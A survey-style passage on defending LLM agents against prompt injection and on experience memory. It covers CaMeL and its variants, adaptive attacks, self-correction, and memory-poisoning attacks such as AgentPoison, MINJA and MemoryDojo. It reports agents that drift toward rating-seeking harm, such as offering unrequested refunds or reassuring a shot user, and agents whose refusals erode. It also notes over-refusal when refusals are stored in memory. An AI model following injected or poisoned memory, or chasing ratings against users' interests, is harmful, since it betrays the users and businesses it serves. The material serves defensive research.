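CaMeL's benefit depends heavily on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, it stopped attacks that otherwise succeeded about half the time. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered an attack success rate that was already only 1.8%, but reduced task completion by 30 percentage points. Ma and colleagues' own defence, ROPE, allows a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. With GPT-5.4-mini, ROPE matched CaMeL's attack success rate of 1.8% and completed 66.7% of the tasks.

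Both of these comparisons come from developers of rival defences, who had less reason to get the best out of CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who extend CaMeL, found a smaller drop in performance with stronger models. They used AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator passes professional tasks to four specialised agents. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the success rate by 13.4 points on average for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, compared with about 27 points for three older models. A better planner seems to recover much of the loss, but a 13-point drop is still large.

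CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent, even though ReWOO's fixed plans used fewer than a loop. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL uses 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. This is probably partly because the planner needs long instructions about the restricted language and the quarantined model adds extra calls.

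### Gaps in the protection

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when one agent calls another. They asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained a hostile instruction, and the orchestrator included the summary in its request to a notification agent. Each agent followed its own plan correctly, but the notification agent's planner had treated the whole request as its user's instruction and added an email to the attacker.

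Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data separately, and its interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two rates differ little on average, but the problem matters for hierarchical designs, which did well in the planning experiments and depend on agents briefing one another.

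Other criticism concerns the labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that CaMeL has no soundness theorem, which would prove mathematically that its rules always block the flows they should. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that labels that follow data but not branches aren't enough for some programs. For example, if a program chooses between two trusted addresses based on a word in the contract, the chosen address has a trusted label even though the caterer controlled the choice.

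CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this gap by also labelling whatever depends on a branch. In the catering task, whether to send the email always depends on a date in the caterer's contract. A strict policy could therefore require the manager's approval even when there is no attack, and it still wouldn't detect when the program wrongly skips the email.

CaMeLoT (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which is built on top of CaMeL, can help with missing actions by checking the whole program before it runs. It maps the program's possible paths and tests whether all of them follow certain rules, such as that every security ticket must end up resolved or escalated. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows it to the planner, which can then repair the program. The catering assistant could have a rule that every path ends either with a cancellation or with a message telling the manager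 which document set the deadline. The check wouldn't detect a false date, but it would prevent the program from ending silently because of one. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

### The price of a fixed plan

Some requests can't have a fixed plan because the instructions are in the untrusted text. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The planner can't determine which tools the task needs without reading the list, but reading it also exposes the planner to anything an attacker has added.

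The tasks that a fixed plan is least able to do are also the most dangerous to give an undefended agent. Ma and colleagues grouped tasks by how much they depend on outside content. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, fixed attacks succeeded 43.3% of the time when the request specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to look up details such as an amount, and 87.5% when outside content determined the action itself. The last figure comes from only 24 attacks, but the three groups ranked in the same order with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

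Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email and calendar assistant would lose little from a fixed plan, since outsiders' text should rarely decide which actions it takes. They didn't measure this, and CaMeL's AgentDojo results look much worse. Some of that loss comes from missing documentation rather than from the design. The planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it, and AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't give the output's format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add those formats to get reasonable results, as CaMeL's own evaluation had done.

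A fixed plan has greater drawbacks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because windows and pop-ups appear unpredictably. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write branches for the situations the agent might meet. The average program had 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for AgentDojo, and about half of its steps never ran. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, this design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. It was also vulnerable to branch steering, since a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could get the agent to click through to an attacker's site.

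Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. For the catering assistant, that means deciding which records count as trusted, who may read each document, and which emails need approval. Foerster et al. and Peters-Gill et al. both ran their experiments without policies, so their results show how well the design protects the order of steps, but not how well a company's policies would protect its data. Peters-Gill et al. explain that any particular set of policies would have been arbitrary. Policies are even harder to write for screen-based agents, because a click at a given position could log in, delete a file or open an advertisement.

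When a policy can't settle a case, the system must ask the user, and people who receive many such requests start approving all of them. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Even an attentive user can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an email can carry stolen data in invisible characters. Reviewing an email is also much harder through a voice assistant than on a desktop.

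CaMeL can make fewer approval requests by letting calls with trusted arguments run without one. The remaining requests should include the reason for the interruption. A manager is more likely to look closely at "this address came from the caterer's PDF" than at "send this email?"

### Whether better models and filters could be enough

Because a fixed plan has such large drawbacks, a company might prefer to rely on a model trained to ignore injections, perhaps with a filter that removes suspicious text. Recent results give this approach some support. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks collected in Gray Swan's public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

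However, these attacks were written in advance, and real attackers can change their approach when an attack fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences based on prompting, training or filtering. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Some of the defences were meant to stop users from misusing a model rather than to protect it from hostile documents, but the ones against prompt injection failed too.

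The contest gave participants time to adapt. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants didn't seem to be running out of ideas. They also knew the exact action they had to trigger and could see the conversation so far, which a real attacker usually can't.

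Kurakin and colleagues tested whether the newest models resist prompt injection or only appear to because the attackers used to test them have become too weak. Teams of AI agents searched for attacks together and shared notes on what worked. They could reliably redirect even models that had looked robust on public tests, and every target became less resistant as the attacking model became more capable. The result may overstate the danger to users, because the attackers only had to trigger a harmless, unrelated tool call, and a model might have refused a harmful one. The researchers also switched off the protections that Google runs outside its Gemini models. Still, a low success rate for last year's attackers is little evidence that a model will resist next year's.

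None of this shows that adaptive attackers can defeat a fixed plan. Ma and colleagues point out that Nasr and colleagues tested no defences of that kind. Ma and colleagues did test CaMeL against adaptive attacks, but allowed only six rounds of rewriting per target, so a more persistent attacker might do better. The main reason to trust a fixed plan is its design, which prevents even a very capable attacker from adding a call to the program if the interpreter works correctly and the planner never sees untrusted text.

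Better training is still useful inside a fixed plan, because the quarantined model may otherwise follow an injected instruction to return a particular date. Training won't help against a forged amendment, which contains no instruction that the model could learn to ignore.

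## Learning from earlier attempts

An agent with a loop or a fixed plan starts every run with the same knowledge. If the catering assistant relies on a superseded contract in November, it may make the same mistake with the cleaning contract in March, because it keeps nothing from the first run. Experience memory saves text or code from one run for use in later ones.

### The cycle

Most versions follow the same cycle.

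1. The agent attempts a task and produces a trajectory.
2. A person, a program or a language model judges the result.
3. A model turns the trajectory and the judgment into a short lesson, a procedure or a piece of code.
4. Software stores this outside the model.
5. In a later run, software retrieves the entries that look relevant and adds them to the prompt.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, give a formal version as part of a study of how such memory can make agents less safe. Each trajectory $\tau$ and its feedback $r$ yield a unit of experience $E$, and the memory is the set $M=\{E_1,\ldots,E_n\}$. For a new task $x$, software selects a relevant subset $M(x)$ and the model answers from both:

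$$y=\pi_\theta\big([x;\,M(x)]\big).$$

The weights $\theta$ never change, so everything the agent has learned is in $M$. A developer can read $M$, copy it to another agent or delete it. The retrieved entries lengthen every call. In the earlier cost example, 500 tokens of lessons per call would add 10,000 tokens to the 20-call run.

Retrying a task is easier for an agent than applying a lesson to a new one. An agent that retries a search for one supplier's current contract only needs to remember that the contract is in the second folder. To find a different supplier's contract, it needs a lesson that also applies to other cases.

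Developers also choose when the memory may change. Zhao and colleagues call the memory offline if it is complete and frozen before use, and online if the agent keeps adding to it. Developers can test a frozen memory like any other part of the system, but an agent with an online memory may behave differently after it has passed its tests.

### Reflexion: criticising a failed attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added one step to a reason-and-act loop. After a failed attempt, a language model reads the trajectory and the result and writes a criticism of what went wrong. The agent then retries the task with that criticism in its prompt. It keeps at most the last three criticisms in memory.

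On ALFWorld, the simulated household, the agent wrote a criticism if it had taken more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action with the same result. Over 12 further rounds, it completed 130 of the 134 chores. The plain ReAct agent could also start again after a failure, but without the criticism, and it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds.

In one published example, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp, and failed after carrying the mug away from the desk with the lamp. In its self-criticism, it wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and its second attempt succeeded. The agent had learned the lamp's location, which was useful only because the simulator puts the room back exactly as it was.

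For programming tasks, the model wrote up to six tests, ran its code against them and revised the code if any failed. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4's success rate rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. The baseline was a single attempt, so some of the gain could have come from trying more than once. On MBPP, a similar set, the rate fell from 80.1% to 77.1% because the model's tests were less reliable. Solutions that passed them were still wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

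Shinn and colleagues separated the effects of testing and criticism on 50 hard problems in the Rust programming language.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Criticism without tests | 52% |
| Tests and retries without criticism | 60% |
| Both | 68% |

Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the table is weak evidence by itself, but it suggests that retries alone didn't produce the gain and that criticism without a test can do harm. On WebShop, the simulated shop, the criticisms didn't help, and the agent showed no improvement after four rounds.

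### Can a model correct itself without feedback?

The 52% in that table was an early sign of a wider dispute over whether models can correct their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that several reported successes depended on access to the correct answers. In those experiments, software compared each answer with the reference answer and stopped the correction process once they matched. Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without this check, allowing up to two rounds of correction.

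| Model and test | First answer | Corrected, with reference answers | Corrected, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA without documents | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

A simple identity explains the pattern. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

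$$\Delta=(1-A)\,R-A\,H.$$

Stopping at the right answer makes $H$ zero, so accuracy can't fall. On multiple-choice questions such as CommonSenseQA, learning that an answer is wrong also rules out one option, which would help even a model that was guessing.

Huang and colleagues list Reflexion among the methods with this problem. The criticism applies to its HotpotQA experiment, where the agent learned after each attempt whether its answer matched the reference. It applies much less to the programming experiments, where the feedback came from running code against tests the model itself had written.

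The identity appears in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 29 open-weight models on three tests. Revision without new evidence lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. The combinations didn't all use the same procedure, so the count is only a rough guide, but it rules out both "always revise" and "never revise" as general advice.

The effect depends heavily on how good the first answers are. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on the maths test. It changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones but corrected 35% of its wrong answers, and it had far more wrong answers to begin with. At the same two rates, a model that started at 95% would lose about 16 percentage points. Even if that model changed only 2% of its right answers to wrong ones and still corrected 35% of its wrong answers, it would lose slightly more than it gained.

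Revision works best where an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested this with logic puzzles (SAT problems) that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. With revision, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. On tests of reasoning and expert knowledge, up to 13.25% of answers changed from right to wrong, and the gains for Gemini Pro were small.

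These improvements took two or three model calls, compared with one for the baseline. Stav and colleagues didn't compare them with a majority vote over several answers from the same model. Huang and colleagues had made that comparison for a related method, in which copies of GPT-3.5 debate one another. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on the maths test and voting scored 88.2%. Anyone selling a system that reviews its own work should therefore have to show that it beats voting with the same number of model calls.

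The catering assistant can usefully recheck its date arithmetic, but rereading the superseded contract won't reveal that a newer one exists.

### Storing code and procedures that worked

Criticism of a failed attempt mostly helps an agent with the same task. To do better on other tasks, the agent can store the parts of successful runs that are likely to come up again.

The agent in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) learns from earlier attempts by saving programs that worked. It plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools from them. GPT-4 writes a program for a task, runs it, and uses the errors and the state of the game to improve it. After each round, a second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the software stores the program with a description of what it does. If the task is still incomplete after four rounds, the agent moves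 on to another. For each new task, the agent retrieves the five most relevant stored programs, which its new program can call.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. The library explains only part of this result. Voyager also chose its own sequence of tasks and checked whether each was complete. Choosing tasks at random cut the number of items by 93%, and removing the completion check cut it by 73%.

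A better test of the library placed the agent in a new world with four unfamiliar tasks and three attempts at each. With the library, the agent succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed about 19 rounds on average. Without it, the agent succeeded in 11 but needed about 30 rounds. So the stored programs mainly saved time, at least for an agent that could already solve the tasks. They did more for AutoGPT, a weaker agent, which went from no successes to four. Three attempts per task are too few for precise estimates.

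*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores written procedures for routines that are likely to recur, such as searching for a product. A language model extracts them from successful trajectories and replaces details with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes a product name to fill in. Each routine has a description and a series of steps, and each step records the page state, the reasoning and the action. The agent can extract routines in advance from example runs (offline) or from its own runs as it works (online). In the online version, it uses only runs that a model judges successful.

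With GPT-4 on WebArena, the online version completed 35.5% of tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent without human-written instructions for the sites. When that earlier agent read web pages in the same format as the online version, it completed 15.0% of tasks and took two more steps per task than the online version.

WebArena builds many of its tasks from shared templates, so a stored routine may be close to a worked answer for the next task. Wang and colleagues checked this by keeping only one task per template. On this smaller set, the agent with memory completed 33.2% of tasks and the same-format baseline completed 20.5%. The gain was 12.7 points, down from 20.5 points on the full set, which suggests that near-repeats accounted for some of the original gain. The smaller set also gave the agent fewer runs to learn from, so the 12.7 points may understate how well the routines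 transfer.

### Learning from failures too

An agent that stores only its successes has no record of mistakes to avoid. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a model judge whether each run had succeeded, then write several short lessons from it, either strategies to repeat after a success or pitfalls to avoid after a failure. Each memory entry has a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself. Software appends the new entries to the memory, and the agent retrieves those most similar to its next task.

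The table shows the share of WebArena tasks that agents completed.

| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 44.1% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8% | 53.9% | 46.3% |

Agent Workflow Memory had produced a large gain with GPT-4, but it gave these newer models little or nothing. A competing team ran the comparison, but the result is plausible, because routines for searching a shop are less useful to a model that can already search one. ReasoningBank's gains were 4.6 to 8.3 points. On SWE-bench Verified its gains were smaller, with scores rising from 34.2% to 38.8% with Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Pro.

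Ouyang and colleagues also gave the agent without memory more attempts. On WebArena's shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 39.0% of tasks with one attempt and 42.2% when it chose the best of five. With memory, it completed 49.7% with one attempt and 55.1% with five attempts and lessons drawn from comparing them. This is the most convincing evidence here that memory can improve results beyond what repeated attempts achieve, although counting only attempts omits the extra model calls for judging runs and writing lessons.

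Lessons from failures contributed some of that gain. With lessons from successes alone, the agent completed 46.5% of the shopping tasks. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) likewise found that failed runs provide guidance that successful ones don't, but that the lesson depends on how the model interprets the failure. Adding failed runs to Agent Workflow Memory, which has no way to mark them as warnings, lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%.

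The judge in these experiments agreed with the true result on only 72.7% of the shopping tasks. Simulated judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time led to similar success rates, though a perfect judge led to the highest. The errors may have had little effect because a lesson about how to filter search results can be sound even if the run it came from failed.

### Editing one document over time

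An agent can also keep a single document of instructions and improve it after each task. The obvious method is to have a model rewrite the whole document each time. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the document had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite shortened the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no document.

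Their method, ACE, prevents this by never rewriting the whole document. The document is a list of entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or misled the agent. One model call attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the trajectory, and a third turns those lessons into a few new entries. Ordinary code adds them to the list, updates the counts and removes near-duplicates.

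On AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications such as email, ACE raised the average score of a ReAct agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4%. The plain agent had no training tasks to learn from, so two methods that did are better comparisons. Putting the training examples straight into the prompt gave 46.0%. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites and tests a prompt, gave 46.4% and needed 1,434 trial runs to ACE's 357, so ACE's advantage didn't come from more trial runs.

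The method also didn't need reference answers on AppWorld, where it reached 57.2% without them because the agent could see whether its code ran. It was less reliable without them on financial tasks. In one of these, FiNER, the model labels figures in company filings with one of 139 categories, and nothing in the environment shows when a label is wrong. When the agent updated its document during use, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% with reference answers and fell to 67.3% without them. Without reference answers, wrong labels lead the agent to add false lessons to the document, which it then uses in later tasks.

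ACE makes prompts longer, but prompt caching keeps the cost down. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of input tokens came from the cache.

### Current models and products

Newer models can still benefit greatly from experience that contains information they can't look up. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, with calendar, task list and email tools. In one set of tasks, the documentation omitted details such as which end of a 1-to-4 priority scale was urgent. Agents new to the tool succeeded 63% of the time, while those that had already completed a similar task succeeded every time.

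With complete documentation, the newcomers succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, so experience could add little. A company may therefore get the same benefit by documenting its tools properly, which also helps on the first run.

The gain depends on the tools staying the same. When Xu and colleagues silently made changes such as reversing the meaning of a value, experienced agents succeeded in only 23% of the tasks with incomplete documentation. These agents had largely stopped checking, and searched the documentation before making a change in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid.

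Memory is also available in commercial products. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes Anthropic's memory tool for developers, which lets a model create, read, update and delete files that persist across conversations. The tool handles the storage and retrieval steps of the cycle, but the developer still has to supply the feedback and decide what the model may write down.

*DelegateEval* (2026), a proposal for evaluating service agents, counts an agent as learning only if there is evidence that past experience changed how it handles new problems. Remembering that a client uses Python 3.10 counts as storage. A buyer can test for learning by running the same unfamiliar tasks with the agent's memory switched on and off.

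### A lesson from the catering contract

Suppose the assistant used the superseded contract and told the manager that the deadline passed eighteen days ago. A model that evaluates the run from its trajectory will probably count it as a success, since no step looks wrong. Agent Workflow Memory would then store the procedure "search for the contract, open the first result, calculate the deadline", and the assistant would keep making the same mistake.

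The assistant can learn something useful only if somebody corrects it. Suppose the manager finds the current contract two days later. The manager could just mark the answer wrong, or also explain that the company had replaced the 90-day contract. *Learning on the Job* (2026) compares these two kinds of feedback. When an agent learns only that it failed, the system restricts the lesson to what went wrong, because the agent can't verify what it should have done. With the explanation, the agent can store a correct procedure, but the wording matters.

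| Stored lesson | Effect on later runs |
|---|---|
| "Reporting a deadline from the first catering contract found was wrong." | The assistant is warned but has no better method |
| "Before relying on a contract's terms, look for other versions and check the company's records for the one in force." | The assistant finds the 60-day contract, and the same check works for other suppliers |
| "When two contracts conflict, use the one with the later date." | The assistant finds the 60-day contract, but later relies on an unsigned draft from another supplier |

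The last lesson overgeneralises from one case. The later contract was in force this time, but a later contract may be unsigned. Running the catering task again wouldn't expose the problem, because the second and third lessons both lead to the right answer there. The developer has to test both lessons on a different supplier's files that include a newer draft.

Some systems have rules that would limit the damage. An entry in *Mem²Evolve* (2026) has a field for the cases it applies to, which could restrict the lesson about dates to signed contracts. The instructions in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) allow high confidence only when several independent runs clearly support a lesson, so a lesson from a single catering contract wouldn't qualify. In *RSIAgent* (2026), the agent compares each new lesson with older entries and revises any contradictions, but that helps only if an older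 entry conflicts with the new lesson.

The manager can also correct the lesson directly. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a paper on robots, points out that people can inspect an explicit memory and fix a rule that is too general, which is hard when the experience is spread across a model's weights. In the catering assistant's memory, the manager would replace "the one with the later date" with "the one the company's records mark as in force". The manager can do this only if the assistant's report lists the stored lessons it used.

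## How stored experience goes wrong

An agent with experience memory can act on a mistake long after the run that produced it. The catering assistant's lesson to prefer the later contract does no harm in November, but in March it leads the assistant to choose an unsigned draft of the cleaning contract. Nothing in the cleaning company's files explains that choice.

Memory also makes test results out of date. If the company tested the assistant in October with an empty memory, and by March its prompts include lessons from hundreds of runs, the October results are for an agent that the company no longer uses.

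### Habits learned from success

Memory can make an agent less safe even without an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and store strategies from its runs. They then asked it to write harmful programs. With the stored strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The other 25% of requests made with the strategies ended in neither a refusal nor a success, so the attack success rate alone understates the drop in refusals.

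The same study looked at agents that learn to chase good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases by hand in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave a history of actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of the time such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a user had been shot, and a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. None of the models behaved this way without the memory.

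Because the researchers wrote these histories, the 60% measures how readily models follow a misleading pattern, not how often one arises. A simulation gives some evidence that such patterns can arise on their own. A customer service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds. Its answers to ten test requests stayed safe until round 60, when they suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then associated refunds with high ratings, and such agents may offer refunds nobody asked for.

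In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 11 newer models, again with 40 designed cases. In customer service, ten of the models went from at most 10% unsafe responses without memory to at least 90% with it. The eleventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe responses in any field. The sales results are harder to interpret because the other ten were already unsafe in 40% to 80% of cases without memory, whereas Shao and colleagues had found no unsafe responses without it. The two studies share authors and a method, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

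Both teams tried to correct this by adding instructions to the prompt. Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories only as references, which raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original rate. Liu and colleagues added safety instructions, which cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses in sales from 100% to zero but left its rate in service at 100%, and made two other models less safe in sales.

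Experience can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own standing instructions. When four models used one agent's rewritten instructions, prompt injections succeeded less often against all of them. For Qwen3-32B, the success rate fell from 53% to 33% of 30 attacks. A third of Moltbook's most popular posts discussed safety, so the agents were reading a lot of security advice.

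### Harmless memories, fewer refusals

Shao and colleagues' coding experiment did not show whether the stored strategies weakened the refusals or whether any long addition to the prompt would have done so. To test this, Zhao and colleagues filled Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines from successful runs, using only harmless tasks: 812 from WebArena for web agents and 269 household chores for simulated robots. They then froze the memory and gave the agents harmful requests from three other sets of tasks. The table shows the attack success rate without and with memory.

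| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
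| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

Claude's rise on BrowserART is only six of 100 tasks and could be chance, but all 21 rates in the table went up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did worse on all three tests here, although it had resisted every misleading history in Liu and colleagues' cases, so a model that doesn't try to get high ratings can still become less likely to refuse.

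The results were similar with ReasoningBank, which keeps adding lessons from successes and failures while the agent works. Attack success rose early and never returned to its starting level. In a run of more than 800 steps with Qwen3-32B, the attack success rate rose from about 52% to over 55%.

As a control, Zhao and colleagues replaced the ReasoningBank lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. On BrowserART, the lessons raised attack success by 5 to 16 percentage points across five models, while the extra instructions raised it by at most 3. GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51% with the lessons, but only to 38% with the extra instructions. On the household test, the extra instructions left every model within 3.3 points of its starting rate. Longer prompts therefore don't explain the rise.

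In the published household prompts, the section with the lessons also includes an instruction to discuss each lesson "and then take action". The control seems to have removed this instruction along with the lessons, so the instruction may explain some of the effect. It is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because retrieving more lessons led to more unsafe responses.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem to stored successes teaching an agent how to act but not when to refrain. They examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In one, the agent was asked to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved a lesson about finding and activating key components, such as lighting, applied it to the candle, and planned to put the burning candle in the cabinet. The lesson is sensible for a lamp, so someone reviewing it alone would have no reason to object.

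Some of the rise, however, comes from greater competence. In some of the household cases, the agent had previously been "safe" only because its answer was badly formatted and couldn't be carried out, and memory fixed the format. This was the main cause in 39% of the cases examined for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 27% for GPT-4o. On BrowserART it was a minor cause for every model.

If memories of acting weaken refusals, storing some refusals might help. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding experience from 50 harmful tasks in which the agent had refused, complied, or done some of each. Memories of complying raised attack success further. Memories of refusing kept it lower, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks because they refused too much. The mixture's results fell in between. A developer who stores refusals should also measure how often the agent refuses legitimate tasks.

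### Who can write to memory

An attacker can exploit the same mechanism by planting an entry. AgentPoison, an early attack published by Chen, Xiang and colleagues in 2024, plants entries that the agent retrieves when a request contains a chosen trigger, but the attacker must be able to write to the memory directly. With MINJA, by Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), the attacker only sends the agent ordinary-looking queries, which lead it to store harmful reasoning itself. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that the attacker still needs access to the agent, which may require a user's credentials. MINJA is therefore most worrying where several people share one memory.

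Newer attacks need only a document, email or web page that the agent will read. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which such text can reach memory:

- The text tells the agent to remember something.
- The agent has standing instructions to save whatever seems useful, and the text seems useful.
- The software summarises a long session into memory, and the summary includes the text.
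- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including a step that the text suggested.

The last three don't require a command in the text. For example, if the caterer's contract includes a line that notices always go to a certain address, the agent could store it in memory as an ordinary fact.

Dash and colleagues tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Attackers got a malicious entry stored in memory in 34% of attempts on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. Once stored, the entry influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes is easier to poison because it saves more freely and puts its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only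 when the model searches it.

A stored entry can stay inactive for a long time. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories about the user that could resurface in several later conversations. Up to 99.8% of attempts to store a false memory succeeded with GPT-5.5, so using a recent model does not guarantee protection at the storage stage.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked a planted memory entry over many sessions. They arranged AgentDojo tasks in sequences and added hostile text to one tool result in the first session. Every later session started with a fresh context window, so the text could affect it only through memory. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. Another model had tuned the hostile text for each system.

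| Memory system | Runs attacked in the first session | Runs attacked in a later session | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4% | 71.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 30.1% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 50.5% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 39.8% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 66.7% | 29.8% |

A test that stopped after the first session would have missed most of these attacks. With Graphiti, the agent followed the hostile text immediately in only 4.3% of runs, but later in 30.1%.

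Planted entries also spread. When an agent acts on one, the software may store a record of that action, which then looks like an established practice. In all five systems, agents later retrieved hostile content from entries written after the original. Over longer sequences of mixed tasks, the effect faded in every system except Letta. The attack was also much weaker when the memory already held about 48 ordinary conversations, affecting at most 5.3% of later tasks and none with Letta. Even then, 45% of runs with Memora included at least one attack.

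### Review before storage

A program, a model or a person can check each entry before the software stores it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such checks in *MemPoison* on 1,227 cases with ten models. Without a defence, planted entries produced the attacker's intended response 62.6% of the time. A consistency check before storage cut this to 20.1%, and a model acting as judge cut it to 17.8%. Combining defences at several stages reduced it to 10.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean tasks.

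The checks were much better at catching some attacks than others. With the consistency check, the rate was 4.8% when one entry contained the whole attack, 22.5% when the attacker split it across several innocent-looking entries, and 27.8% when the entry mattered only in a particular situation, such as preparing the monthly accounts.

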